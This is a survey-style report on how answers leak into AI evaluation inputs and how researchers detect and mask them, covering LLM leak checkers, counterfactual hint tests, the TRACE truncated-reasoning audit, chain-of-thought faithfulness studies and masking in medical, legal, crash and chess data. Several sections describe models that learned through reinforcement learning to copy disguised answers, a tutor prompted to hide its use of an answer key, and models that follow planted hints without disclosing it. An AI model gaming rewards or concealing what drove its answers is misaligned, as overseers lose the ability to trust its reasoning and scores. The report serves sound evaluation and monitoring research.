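A language model can recognize a paraphrase that a word search would miss. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, used a language model to check whether hints for hard math problems gave away the answers. A small model wrote the hints, and a larger model then tried to solve each problem. The larger model solved 39.2% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts with hints, compared with 19.0% without them. This gain would mean little if the hints contained the answers.

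Labiad and colleagues gave the checker each hint along with the correct answer and asked whether the hint stated or revealed it. They avoided a word search because a short answer can match a hint by coincidence, as when the answer is 2 and the hint mentions two cases. The checker flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. Even if the larger model solved all of those problems only because of the leak, they would account for 3 of the 20 points gained.

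This reasoning depends on the checker missing few leaks. The checker was instructed not to solve the problem itself and to answer "no" if a hint gave only part of the setup. It would therefore miss a hint that stops one easy step short of the answer.

In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) used a similar check on 188 difficult lung cases. They asked a language model to find any phrase in the first description of the patient that directly stated the confirmed diagnosis, then removed it. The prompt printed in the paper does not name the diagnosis, so the model may have to guess which disease in the text is the answer. It could flag an old diagnosis of asthma that is unrelated to the current illness. It could also miss the name of a drug that doctors prescribe for only one disease, because the prompt covers only direct statements.

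Asking whether the text implies the answer would catch the drug but also raise more false alarms. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) describes a checker that judged whether a note mentioned or implied a sensitive diagnosis. When it relied on symptoms alone, it agreed poorly with human annotators, so the researchers reviewed all of those positive judgments by hand. The same mistake would be serious in a search for leaks, because a diagnostic model is supposed to use symptoms as evidence.

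Such checkers can make many errors. In *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), which tests whether medical answers reveal private facts about patients, an automatic checker matched human judgement on 74.7% of the answers. Two people judging the same answers agreed 85.4% of the time, so some of the checker's mismatches come from answers that are hard for anyone to judge.

When leaks are rare, even a fairly accurate checker will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 60 of 2,000 records leak the answer, and the checker catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 54 records that leak and 97 that don't. Somebody has to read the flagged records before deciding what to do with them, and should also read a random sample of the unflagged records to estimate how many leaks the checker missed.

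People can read all of a small dataset. *MedReaMM* (2026), a set of diagnostic cases with images, had three medical students look for leaks, and removed a case if at least two of them found one in the text. The students also checked whether the images showed something from after the diagnosis, such as a patient who was already recovering.

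## Telling whether a model used the leaked answer

A model may ignore a leaked answer and work from the evidence, even if a baseline given only the field containing the leak scores well. To test whether the model used the field, researchers remove it, replace its contents with a wrong answer, cut the model's written reasoning short, or check whether the reasoning mentions the field. The results can differ because each test measures something different.

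### Removing the field

The simplest test is to run the model on the same records with and without the field that leaks the answer. If accuracy falls without the field, the field probably helped, although part of the fall may come from losing other useful information in it. The size of the fall is a poor measure of how many outputs the field determined, because a model may take the answer from the field whenever it is there and work it out only when it isn't.

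In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters each, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In the training data, the label "(Reward: 5)" always appeared next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. Without any labels, the models got 72–78% of new questions right on average. When Jia and Wu moved the "5" to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time.

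These labels determined nearly all of the model's answers, but a team that deleted them as a check might have concluded that they determined only about a quarter. Accuracy would presumably have dropped from nearly 100% to between 72% and 78%, and that drop counts only the questions that the model couldn't answer without the labels.

Removing the label was more revealing on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that Jia and Wu turned into multiple-choice questions. Without the label, models trained with one that was always right solved 32–41% of the problems, while models trained with one that was right half the time solved 81–87%. Jia and Wu don't offer a cause for the difference between the two datasets, because the prompts and training settings also differed.

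### Replacing the field with a wrong answer

A more direct test puts the field and the evidence in conflict. The researcher writes a wrong answer into the field, leaves the rest of the record alone and counts how often the output matches the planted answer. Some outputs would have matched anyway, so the count needs a baseline:

excess following = share of outputs matching the planted answer − share giving that same answer when the field is absent.

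Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, describe replacing the hint with a wrong answer as a stricter test than removing it. A model that can solve the problem without the hint will pass when the hint is removed, but if it relies on the hint when one is present, it will fail when the hint is wrong.

For comparison, Jia and Wu also trained models on the same questions without labels. These models chose the marked wrong option only 12–16% of the time. The wording of the label hardly mattered during training, since the nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward". Telling the models to ignore the label didn't help, and two of them still followed the label on 97% and 100% of the questions.

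The more reliable the label had been, the more often the model followed it. On a set of science exam questions, a model followed a wrong label 5.3% of the time if the label had been right half the time in training, and 94.6% of the time if it had always been right. Some leaking fields are also perfectly reliable, such as the total score in the autism data, which determined every toddler's label.

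Some of this habit may predate the training. A model that Jia and Wu trained on general instructions, without any labeled questions, followed the wrong label on 59.7% of the test questions. Training on plain questions may therefore suppress an existing tendency to follow labels, while training on labeled questions leaves it in place.

The test should count how often the model gives the planted answer, not just how far its accuracy falls. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o problems from AIME, a difficult math competition. It solved 17.5% of them without a hint, 70.8% when the prompt contained a supposedly leaked correct answer, and 10.0% when the leaked answer was wrong. The wrong answer lowered accuracy by only 7.5 points, but accuracy could not have fallen by more than 17.5. The model could have copied the wrong answer on most of the problems it failed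 without a hint, and its accuracy would have been the same.

Replacing the leaked answer with a different one can also understate how much a model relies on the leak, because the model may copy a plausible answer but reject one that conflicts with the rest of the record. In a crash narrative, changing "transported to a university hospital" to "declined treatment" would be a fair test only if nothing else in the text mentioned an ambulance.

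### Cutting the reasoning short

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can look like a real derivation even when the answer came from a leak. Wang and colleagues developed TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) to test for such cases. The test is based on the assumption that copying an answer takes less work than finding it, so a model that copies should be able to answer before it has written much.

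The tester cuts the reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately at each one. If p(f) is the share of these forced answers that are correct after a fraction f of the reasoning, and the cuts are at f₁, f₂, …, fₘ, the score is the area under the curve of p:

score = Σ (fⱼ₊₁ − fⱼ) × (p(fⱼ) + p(fⱼ₊₁)) / 2, summed from j = 1 to m − 1.

This area differs from the AUROC, despite the similar name. With cuts at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, a model that answers correctly at every cut scores 0.9, and one that answers correctly only at the 100% cut scores (1.00 − 0.75) × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.125.

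Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on small models that they trained on math problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each prompt began with the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number, and the models learned to copy it. They used wrong IDs to identify which responses depended on copying, then checked whether TRACE could detect those responses. They flagged a response if its score exceeded the model's average score from before this training.

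For a model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE had an F1 score close to 1.0. A model with 72 billion parameters that read the reasoning for signs of cheating scored about 0.7. On coding problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a model with 32 billion parameters that read the reasoning scored below 0.1.

TRACE can also point to a leak that nobody knew about. In another experiment, only about 25% of the math problems included the disguised answer. Wang and colleagues sorted the responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the problem IDs as a difference.

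The method works only if the task takes some reasoning. A model that can answer without reasoning, or that keeps writing long after reaching the answer, will score high without any leak. If the model was already copying before the training, the threshold will be too high and the method will miss some cases.

### A tutor with an answer key

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* that if TRACE is used on a leak in the prompt, the model can still see the leaked answer when it has to answer early. It can therefore copy the answer, whatever its reasoning contains.

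One study examined an AI math tutor that has the teacher's answer key. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, explained solutions to 1,000 GSM8K problems with no key, with a correct key, and with a wrong key (the correct answer plus one). When the model had a key, the prompt told it to use the key privately and write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem.

| Key in the prompt | Final answers correct | Forced answers correct at the 10% cut | Median TRACE score |
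|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.782 | 0.113 | 0.375 |
| Correct | 0.891 | 0.997 | 0.900 |
| Wrong | 0.613 | 0.051 | 0.125 |

With a correct key, the tutor seems to reach the answer almost at once. Shen and colleagues then repeated the test using the explanations the model had written with the correct key, cut at the same points, but removed the key from the prompt before asking for an answer. The share of correct answers at the 10% cut fell from 0.997 to 0.126. The median score fell from 0.900 to 0.375, the same as with no key.

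In one problem, Pamela uses an ounce of sunscreen for every hour outdoors and will be outside 4 hours a day for 8 days. She needs 4 × 8 = 32 ounces, which is 32 / 8 = 4 bottles of 8 ounces each. Without a key, the model's explanation ended with the right answer, but every forced answer before the end was wrong, for a score of 0.125. With the correct key visible, the model answered 4 at every cut and scored 0.900. With the key masked, the same explanation led to an answer of 8 at the 25% cut and 5 at the 75% cut. The model answered 4 only when it had the whole explanation, so the score fell back to 0.125.

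Shen and colleagues use these tests to separate three claims. The weakest is that the answer is available to the model. When the prompt contained the correct key and no explanation, the model answered 998 of the 1,000 problems correctly, compared with 116 without the key. This doesn't prove that the model uses the key when it writes a full explanation. In 109 cases, its explanation ended with a wrong answer even though the right one was in the prompt.

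Giving the model the wrong key tests whether its output depends on the key. With the wrong key, the model got 387 problems wrong, and in 272 of them (70.3%) its answer was the number in the key. Without a key, it got only 218 problems wrong. Even if all 218 of those errors had been one too high, and so matched the wrong key, that would leave 54 matching answers to attribute to the key. But the model solved 613 problems despite the wrong key, so it didn't follow the key every time.

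A separate claim is that the explanation itself carries the answer, so that someone could recover it early from the text alone. The masked test gives little support for this. On the 746 problems that the model solved both with no key and with the correct key, Shen and colleagues found that the average masked score was 0.009 lower for explanations written with the key, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −0.020 to 0.003). Across all 1,000 problems, masking lowered the average score by 0.53 and left it only 0.02 above the score with no key. The early answers therefore came almost entirely from the prompt.

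The key could therefore change the tutor's answer without making it possible to work out that answer from an earlier point in the explanation. These results come from one small model, one set of problems and one kind of wrong key, so the rates could be very different for other tutors.

The original TRACE results still stand. Wang and colleagues left the disguised answer in the prompt, but models trained without it kept low scores on the same prompts. A problem ID helps only a model that has learned what it means, while almost any model can read a key labeled as the correct answer. So for a leak as obvious as the key, a high TRACE score means little without a second score taken with the leak masked.

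### Reading whether the model mentions the leak

The easiest test is to read the model's reasoning and see whether it mentions the leaking field. To study how well this works, researchers plant a hint that points to a wrong answer. They check whether the model switches to that answer and, if so, whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted cues such as a suggested answer. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested two newer models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, including an answer placed in metadata. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did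 so in 39%. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

These rates are low, but they are probably even lower for older models that weren't trained to reason. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention cues significantly more often than models without that training.

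Later studies cover many more models. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 math problems with irrelevant details, such as a stray number or a friend's wrong answer.

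| Study | Models | Planted text | Answer followed it or became wrong | Reasoning mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | Some of the 11 | Metadata tag | 15.5% | 40.0% of all answers |
| Mehta | Some of the 11 | A user's opinion | 45.5% | 43.6% of all answers |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o | Misleading text | 1.3% | 13.0% of all answers |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Misleading text | 1.2% | 75.0% of all answers |
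| Young | 12 open-weight models | Answer key in metadata | About 26% | 69.9% of changed answers |
| Young | 12 open-weight models | "You answered this before" | About 11% | 35.5% of changed answers |

The last column mixes two measures. Mehta and Sun et al. both count mentions of the hint across all answers, including those where the model ignored it. In one of Mehta's trials, a tag marked a wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly chose "gross domestic product" and didn't mention the tag, but the tag hadn't affected its answer, so there was no influence to disclose. Mehta's overall rate of 20.7% is not comparable with Anthropic's 25%, which covers only answers where the model used the hint.

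Another limitation of Sun and colleagues' rates is that they count the friend's answer as mentioned only if the model rejected it in nearby words, so a response that openly adopted the answer could not count. The 75% rate shows that Claude Sonnet 4 often pointed out misleading text, but not that the model is open about relying on such text.

Two studies that count the same thing can report very different rates. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints in 39% of changed answers in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three reasons for the gap: his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and he defined a mention more broadly. A second way of classifying the responses in his study raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

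The result also depends on which text the reviewer reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final response separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning, which users may not see. In 11.8%, they appeared in neither place. Some matches were probably unrelated to the hint, because the search words included common ones such as "source" and "evaluation", but a reviewer who reads only the final response will clearly miss many cases where the reasoning mentions the hint.

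Asking the model directly isn't a reliable alternative. Mehta asked the models after each answer whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. But that is a leading question, and models can report hints that don't exist. When Mehta told them in advance to check for hints, they reported hints in 68.2% of the questions that had none. The same instruction raised the share of wrong hints they followed from 29.5% to 53.2%.

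Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating a model's failure to mention a hint as proof that its stated reasoning is false. A short explanation can't list every influence, so the reasoning may be accurate but incomplete. They sampled several answers to each question from three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one of the models mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata. Of the hints they tested, metadata is the closest to a leaking field, so their objection is weakest for the kind of hint most relevant to this report. Reasoning that may be incomplete also can't rule out that the model used the leak.

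### Simple hints and hints that need calculation

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) includes the newest models in these studies. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer. A metadata tag beside each question gave a wrong answer.

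All 11 models chose the planted answer more often with a hint than without one. Dhoot and colleagues measured hidden reliance as the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus the share on which it chose the same answer without a hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. How often a model followed hints was not related to how often it failed to mention them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but mentioned them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and left the largest share unmentioned.

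Dhoot and colleagues then replaced the plain answer with a calculation. One hint was (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and gives option C. For most models, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell close to the rate without a hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation.

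Marioriyad and colleagues saw a similar change with Gemini 2 Flash on the AIME problems. The model never mentioned a professor's correct answer when the prompt stated it outright, but did so 78% of the time when the prompt gave it as a short calculation, probably because models have to write the calculation down to get the result. Dhoot and colleagues cannot rule out that models are less likely to follow a hint once they have to work it out in writing.

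Most leaking fields are closer to a plainly stated answer than to one the model has to calculate. A model can use the word "transported" or a diagnosis code without working anything out, so reasoning that never mentions the field is weak evidence that the model ignored it. None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and the rates vary too much between models, even those from the same developer, to assume they apply to newer ones.

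## Masking leaked answers and what masking leaves behind

If a team cannot be sure that a model ignored a leaked answer, it can remove the answer from the input. A crude way is to drop a whole field, and a more thorough way is to rebuild the input from records that already existed at decision time. Either method can leave residual leakage, which is information about the answer that remains after masking, and can cause information loss by hiding legitimate evidence.

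### Withholding a whole field

Sometimes the answer is in a separate field, which the team can withhold from the model. US records of aviation accidents, for example, have one field for the investigators' analysis and another for the probable cause. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had a small language model extract hazards, human errors, consequences and other safety details from 300 of these records, and gave it only the analysis. They also hid the probable cause from the software that chose worked examples for the prompt, and from the three reviewers who wrote the reference answers. If the reviewers had read the probable cause, their answers could have included causes that the analysis never mentions, and the model would have lost points for failing to guess them.

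Withholding a whole field is simple because nobody has to decide which of its words reveal the answer, but the same information may appear elsewhere. Investigators presumably write the analysis to explain the accident, so it will often contain the cause too. That does no harm in a coding task like this one, but if a model had to work out the cause from the facts of the flight, the team would have to withhold the analysis as well.

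The study does not show how much the probable-cause field would have helped. An earlier system that used the field identified causes with about 95% accuracy, while the small model's best F1 score on all 300 records was 32%. But Nanyonga and colleagues point out that the two studies used different models and measures.

### Masking every number

When the answer can appear anywhere in a long text, withholding a single field won't remove it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* describes this problem in two legal datasets. One has about 66,000 Indian cases, labeled with the relevant sections of the Indian Penal Code, and the other has 11,000 European Court of Human Rights cases, labeled with the articles that a state allegedly violated. One Indian case description mentions a police report under "Sections 498A, 506B, 324", and two of those three sections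 are among the correct labels.

The researchers replaced every number in every description with a fixed character. They had considered masking only the section numbers, but courts write these in many ways ("302/34", for example), and some would have been missed. Masking every number also hides dates and sums of money, but the researchers argue that these rarely matter for predicting statutes.

That is probably true of most dates, but other numbers can matter a great deal. In one of the European cases, a man awaiting removal from Russia shared an 8.7-square-metre cell with five other detainees. The mask hides the size of the cell, which is strong evidence of degrading treatment.

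The mask also leaves revealing text in place. Another European description refers to "the prohibition of discrimination pursuant to Article 14". Masking the number leaves "prohibition of discrimination", which is the title of Article 14. If the mask replaces only the digits in "498A", the remaining letter narrows the possible sections, because most sections of the code don't have one.

The researchers give no score for their own models without the mask, so the size of the leak in these datasets is unknown. Some earlier models scored slightly higher, but it is unclear whether their inputs included the section numbers.

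### Masking a list of phrases

Masking only a list of revealing phrases removes less of the text, but someone has to find the phrases. For their study of Texas crashes, Chhetri and colleagues started with 22 expressions chosen in advance, then searched the narratives for up to 75 more phrases of one to three words. Each new phrase had to appear in at least five narratives, contain a word root related to severity or emergency response, and be strongly associated with one of the three injury grades. The search found "were transported" and "university hospital", which the first 22 expressions would have missed.

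The measure of association was the log-odds. Suppose a phrase appears in a of the A narratives with a given grade, and in b of the B other narratives. In its simplest form, without the smoothing that Chhetri and colleagues used, the measure is

log-odds = ln( [a / (A − a)] / [b / (B − b)] ).

A phrase qualified if this figure was at least 2.5 or at most −2.5. Since e^2.5 is about 12, the odds of finding the phrase had to be at least about 12 times higher or lower in that grade than in the others.

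Some strong clues fall short of this threshold. The training set had 3,346 crashes, of which about 340 were severe or fatal. If a phrase appears in 34 of those 340 narratives and in 34 of the other 3,006, its log-odds are ln( [34 / 306] / [34 / 2,972] ), or about 2.3, so it stays in the text unless it is one of the original 22. Yet half of the crashes with this phrase are severe or fatal, compared with about a tenth of all crashes. Masking also misses less direct clues, such as an officer's careful measurements of skid marks, because it requires a particular word root.

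Chhetri and colleagues report two main measures of the mask's effect. Recall of severe cases is the share of severe or fatal crashes that the model grades as severe. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three grades. Each F1 score combines the share of that grade's crashes that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that grade that are correct. Because the average is unweighted, the rare severe grade counts as much as the common ones.

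The test set had 718 crashes, 73 of them severe or fatal.

| Model's input | Macro-F1, unmasked | Macro-F1, masked | Severe recall, unmasked | Severe recall, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded fields only | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Narrative only | 0.516 | 0.502 | 0.329 | 0.274 |
| Both, in one model | 0.533 | 0.522 | 0.493 | 0.438 |
| Both, averaging two models | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.425 | 0.384 |

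The drops in macro-F1 are small. For comparison, the 95% interval for Gemma, a language model and the best performer on masked narratives, ran from 0.507 to 0.583. The drops in recall come from only three or four crashes out of 73. Chhetri and colleagues conclude that the revealing phrases helped the models. Scores consistently fell with masking, but there are too few crashes to establish the size of the effect. Gemma ran only on masked narratives, so its drop is unknown.

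With masked narratives, macro-F1 was still about 0.05 to 0.07 higher than with coded fields alone. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this gain to legitimate information about how the crash happened, but some of it could come from residual leakage. They note that the models still classified some moderate crashes as severe because language about the emergency response remained after masking.

### Several masks and a final check

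Published medical case reports are harder to clean because the diagnosis can appear in many places. In *MMRareBench*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2026) used such reports to build a test of 1,756 questions, each with medical images, about 403 rare diseases. They removed each report's title, abstract and conclusion, then replaced the diagnosis and all its other names in Orphanet, a standard catalog of rare diseases, with a placeholder. They also hid figure and table captions. An automatic check rejected any case in which the disease's standard name remained.

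The masks depend on the question. Questions about treatment include the diagnosis, because a doctor planning treatment would already know it. For questions about which test to order next, Ning and colleagues also cut the report off at a certain point in time, so the model can't see which tests the doctors chose.

A language model wrote the questions, and a second automatic audit then removed about 30% of them. The audit checked for leaked answers, formatting errors and faulty images together, so the 30% does not measure leakage alone. People then checked questions from the remaining set.

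A check for names would still miss a drug that doctors give for only one disease. Ning and colleagues describe a time cutoff only for the questions about tests, so the text for a diagnosis question could include the treatment. The best model scored 76.6 out of 100 on diagnosis, but it is hard to know how much such clues contributed without a comparison on uncut or differently cut reports.

Cao and Chen release their lung cases in stages. The model first receives only the cleaned initial description, then results only for the tests it has ordered. This keeps later findings out of the first stage, including any that a word list would miss.

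### Rebuilding the input from earlier records

A team can also leave out the late text and build the input from records that predate the decision. It then has to establish each record's true age, which can be surprisingly hard.

Researchers who test forecasting models on past events often let the models search the web, but only for pages dated before the event. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audits this method with 393 questions on Google and 389 on DuckDuckGo. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some sites had updated an old page or placed links to newer stories beside it, and some pages had the wrong date.

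These leaks greatly improved the forecasts. The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.10 with pages that stated the answer or strongly hinted at it.

Search results can also leak the answer when the pages' text and dates are genuine, because current rankings reflect later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022. The top results included articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel–Hamas conflict only in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" returned mostly ordinary results about the date. The choice of pages was therefore a clue, much like the choice of details in text written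 with hindsight.

The audit of date filters recommends frozen copies of the web with reliable timestamps. These would exclude later edits, but a current search engine could still pick pages that later turned out to matter. A strict test would also need a search ranking from the same period.

### Four versions of the same patient

Hospital records are better for comparing early and late texts, because hospitals create some of them when the patient arrives and others after discharge. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) uses this difference in timing to examine tests of diagnostic AI agents. These tests usually begin with a short description of the patient, which a language model may have written from the discharge summary. Doctors already know the diagnosis when they write that summary.

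Zhu and colleagues took 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering 50 common groups of diagnoses, and prepared four versions of the cases. In the main comparison, four open language models read each version of 1,053 cases and chose among the 50 groups. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Version | What the model read | Accuracy | Accuracy with diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
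| Benchmark summary | A language model's account of the patient before arrival, written from the later record | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Discharge history | The history section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |
| Presentation | Sex, the nurse's first assessment, allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Main complaint | Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |

The benchmark's instructions already required the summary writer to leave out everything after arrival and not to imply a diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues then used a filter from an existing benchmark to reject any summary that directly stated the diagnosis, which removed 34.6% of the summaries. Of those that passed, 46.9% still contained a diagnosis word.

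Even so, these words don't explain the higher scores. Deleting diagnosis terms lowered accuracy by three to five points in all four versions, so the gaps between them barely changed. Compared with the presentation version, the models scored 14.2 points higher with the summary before the deletion and 14.8 points higher after it. With the discharge history, they scored 19.8 points higher before and 20.3 points higher after.

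The researchers then deleted other kinds of words from the summaries and trained a simple text classifier on what was left. With words about diagnoses, tests, treatments, the hospital stay and past history removed, the classifier still chose the right group 49.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% from the main complaint alone. Many of its most useful words described symptoms. "Melena" (black stools) pointed to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" to a blocked intestine.

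Zhu and colleagues found the gap while exploring the data, after several planned tests came out negative, so they wrote down a rule for success and repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients from the same hospital. The gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points, which met the rule. The style of the text didn't explain the gaps either, because rewriting the presentation version as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Changing the wording of the prompt, however, reduced one model's gaps from 14.9 and 20.7 points to 10.0 and 7.1.

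### Why the gap is an upper bound

Hindsight does not explain all of the 14 to 20 point gap. When a patient arrives, a doctor asks how the illness began and what has happened since. MIMIC-IV has no notes from emergency doctors, so the presentation version lacks the answers, and some of the gap must come from this missing information.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient. The record from her arrival describes a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The later summary adds that she had passed black, tarry stools for two days and was taking ibuprofen every day for knee pain. These details point to bleeding in the gut without naming it. The text doesn't show whether a doctor learned them by asking her on arrival or the writer picked them out afterwards because they fit the diagnosis.

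The bound is approximate because the presentation version may also contain some hindsight. Its lists of allergies, past illnesses and family history come from the discharge summary, and 32% of these versions contain a diagnosis term, though some of those terms are for chronic conditions doctors already knew about. Any hindsight probably matters little, since the models did almost as well with only the patient's sex and main complaint.

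The gap was largest for conditions that doctors usually confirm with a scan or a procedure, such as intestinal obstruction (48 points) and abdominal hernia (45 points). The summary did not help for nausea and vomiting, where the main complaint is nearly the diagnosis. This pattern is consistent with either hindsight or a good conversation with the patient.

The gap also shrank when models could order tests. Six agents could each request up to eight examinations and see the patient's real results. They were right 30.7% of the time starting from the presentation version, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history. The test results presumably supplied some of what the early record lacked. Only two agents, which had close scores, swapped places in the ranking. So a benchmark with hindsight in its descriptions may still show which model is better, even though its scores are too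 high.

The builders of these benchmarks have worried more about invented test results. If an agent orders a test that the real patient never had, another model makes up the result, often with access to the final diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues found that this access made invented laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing.

Cases in which laboratory tests usually settle the diagnosis may be an exception. In 175 such cases, one agent's top five guesses included the right diagnosis 8 percentage points more often with invented results than with real ones. The model that invented the results had often replaced a normal value, unusual for the disease, with the typical abnormal one. But the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and the sample is small.

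### When the placeholder is a clue

Zhu and colleagues also found that a mask can make the answer easier to guess. They trained simple text classifiers on the unmasked texts, on copies with a placeholder in place of each diagnosis term, and on copies with the terms deleted.

| Text | Unmasked | Placeholder | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark summary | 49.1% | 52.5% | 49.5% |
| Discharge history | 55.9% | 57.4% | 55.8% |

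The placeholder raised accuracy by 3.4 points for the summaries and 1.5 for the histories. A likely reason is that the number and position of the placeholders show how often and where a doctor named a diagnosis. If texts about heart failure usually name it twice and texts about appendicitis rarely name it, a text with two placeholders is more likely to be about heart failure. In the unmasked text, this pattern is spread over many different words, but the placeholder replaces them with a single word that a classifier can count.

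Using placeholders or deletion made little difference for language models. The smallest model's advantage from the summary was 14.4 points with placeholders and 14.8 with deletion. These models had not been trained on the masked texts, so they had no chance to learn what the number of placeholders meant.

The finding suggests that the masked phrases in the crash study may have contributed more than the drop in scores indicates. The study's text classifiers learned from narratives in which a placeholder replaced each masked phrase. A narrative with many placeholders may well describe a crash with injuries, so the classifiers could have recovered some of the masked information from the placeholders.

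Zhu and colleagues recommend deletion when a text classifier will evaluate the result. Deletion can also leave traces. If a note reads "known and takes insulin", a reader can see that something is missing and guess from the mention of insulin, which neither form of masking would remove, that it was diabetes.

### Counseling dialogues and chess explanations

Masking made almost no difference to classifier performance in *Note2Narr*'s audit of AI-written counseling dialogues. The researchers first searched for label codes and exact copies of the labels, and found none. They then masked disease names, severity terms and diagnostic phrases, and tested four text classifiers on 45 students kept out of the training data. The area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over 19 labels, changed by at most 0.005. For the best classifier it stayed at about 0.405, and for one of the others it rose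 slightly.

The researchers conclude that explicit wording was not the only source of the classifiers' performance. That seems right, but the test could hardly have detected a small effect. Condition and severity appeared together for only about 6% of students, which would be about three of the 45. The 95% interval for the best masked score was 0.341 to 0.559.

A more serious problem is that the label helped to shape the rest of the text. One part of the AI system checked whether each exchange matched the student's diagnosis and could rewrite exchanges that didn't. A dialogue may therefore include a symptom that the student never mentioned, added to fit the label. Masking a list of diagnostic terms would not remove such a symptom. When the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, the AUROC fell from 0.739 to an average of 0.509. This confirms that the dialogues contain information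 about the labels, but it can't show how much of it came from the students and how much from the rewriting.

Masking can also remove nearly all of a leak. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had language models choose chess moves and explain them. A second model then had to guess the chosen move from the board and the explanation. A strict mask removed the move itself from the explanation, and a maximal mask also removed square names, mentions of a piece on a particular square, and direct descriptions of the move.

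| What the second model saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |
| Board and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |

Almost all of the information about the move was in the explicit mentions of it. The little that remained after masking could be due to chance. These tests used only 50 puzzles, and the second model returned a readable move in fewer than half of the masked attempts, which may have hidden some remaining leakage.

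The result also depended on which model did the guessing. On a larger set of strictly masked explanations, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38–40% of the moves, while Llama and Qwen recovered 6–10%. GPT-4.1-mini had originally chosen those moves, so it might have picked many of them again from the board alone. Still, a team that checks a masked text with a weak model can't assume that a stronger or more closely related model would fail to recover the answers.

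Less of the text depends on the answer in chess than in the hospital cases. A move has a short, exact name, and much of the surrounding explanation could fit many moves. In a discharge summary, the diagnosis can influence which symptoms the doctor mentions, in what order and in how much detail.

### Matching the method to the leak

Each of the five kinds of leak calls for a different method.

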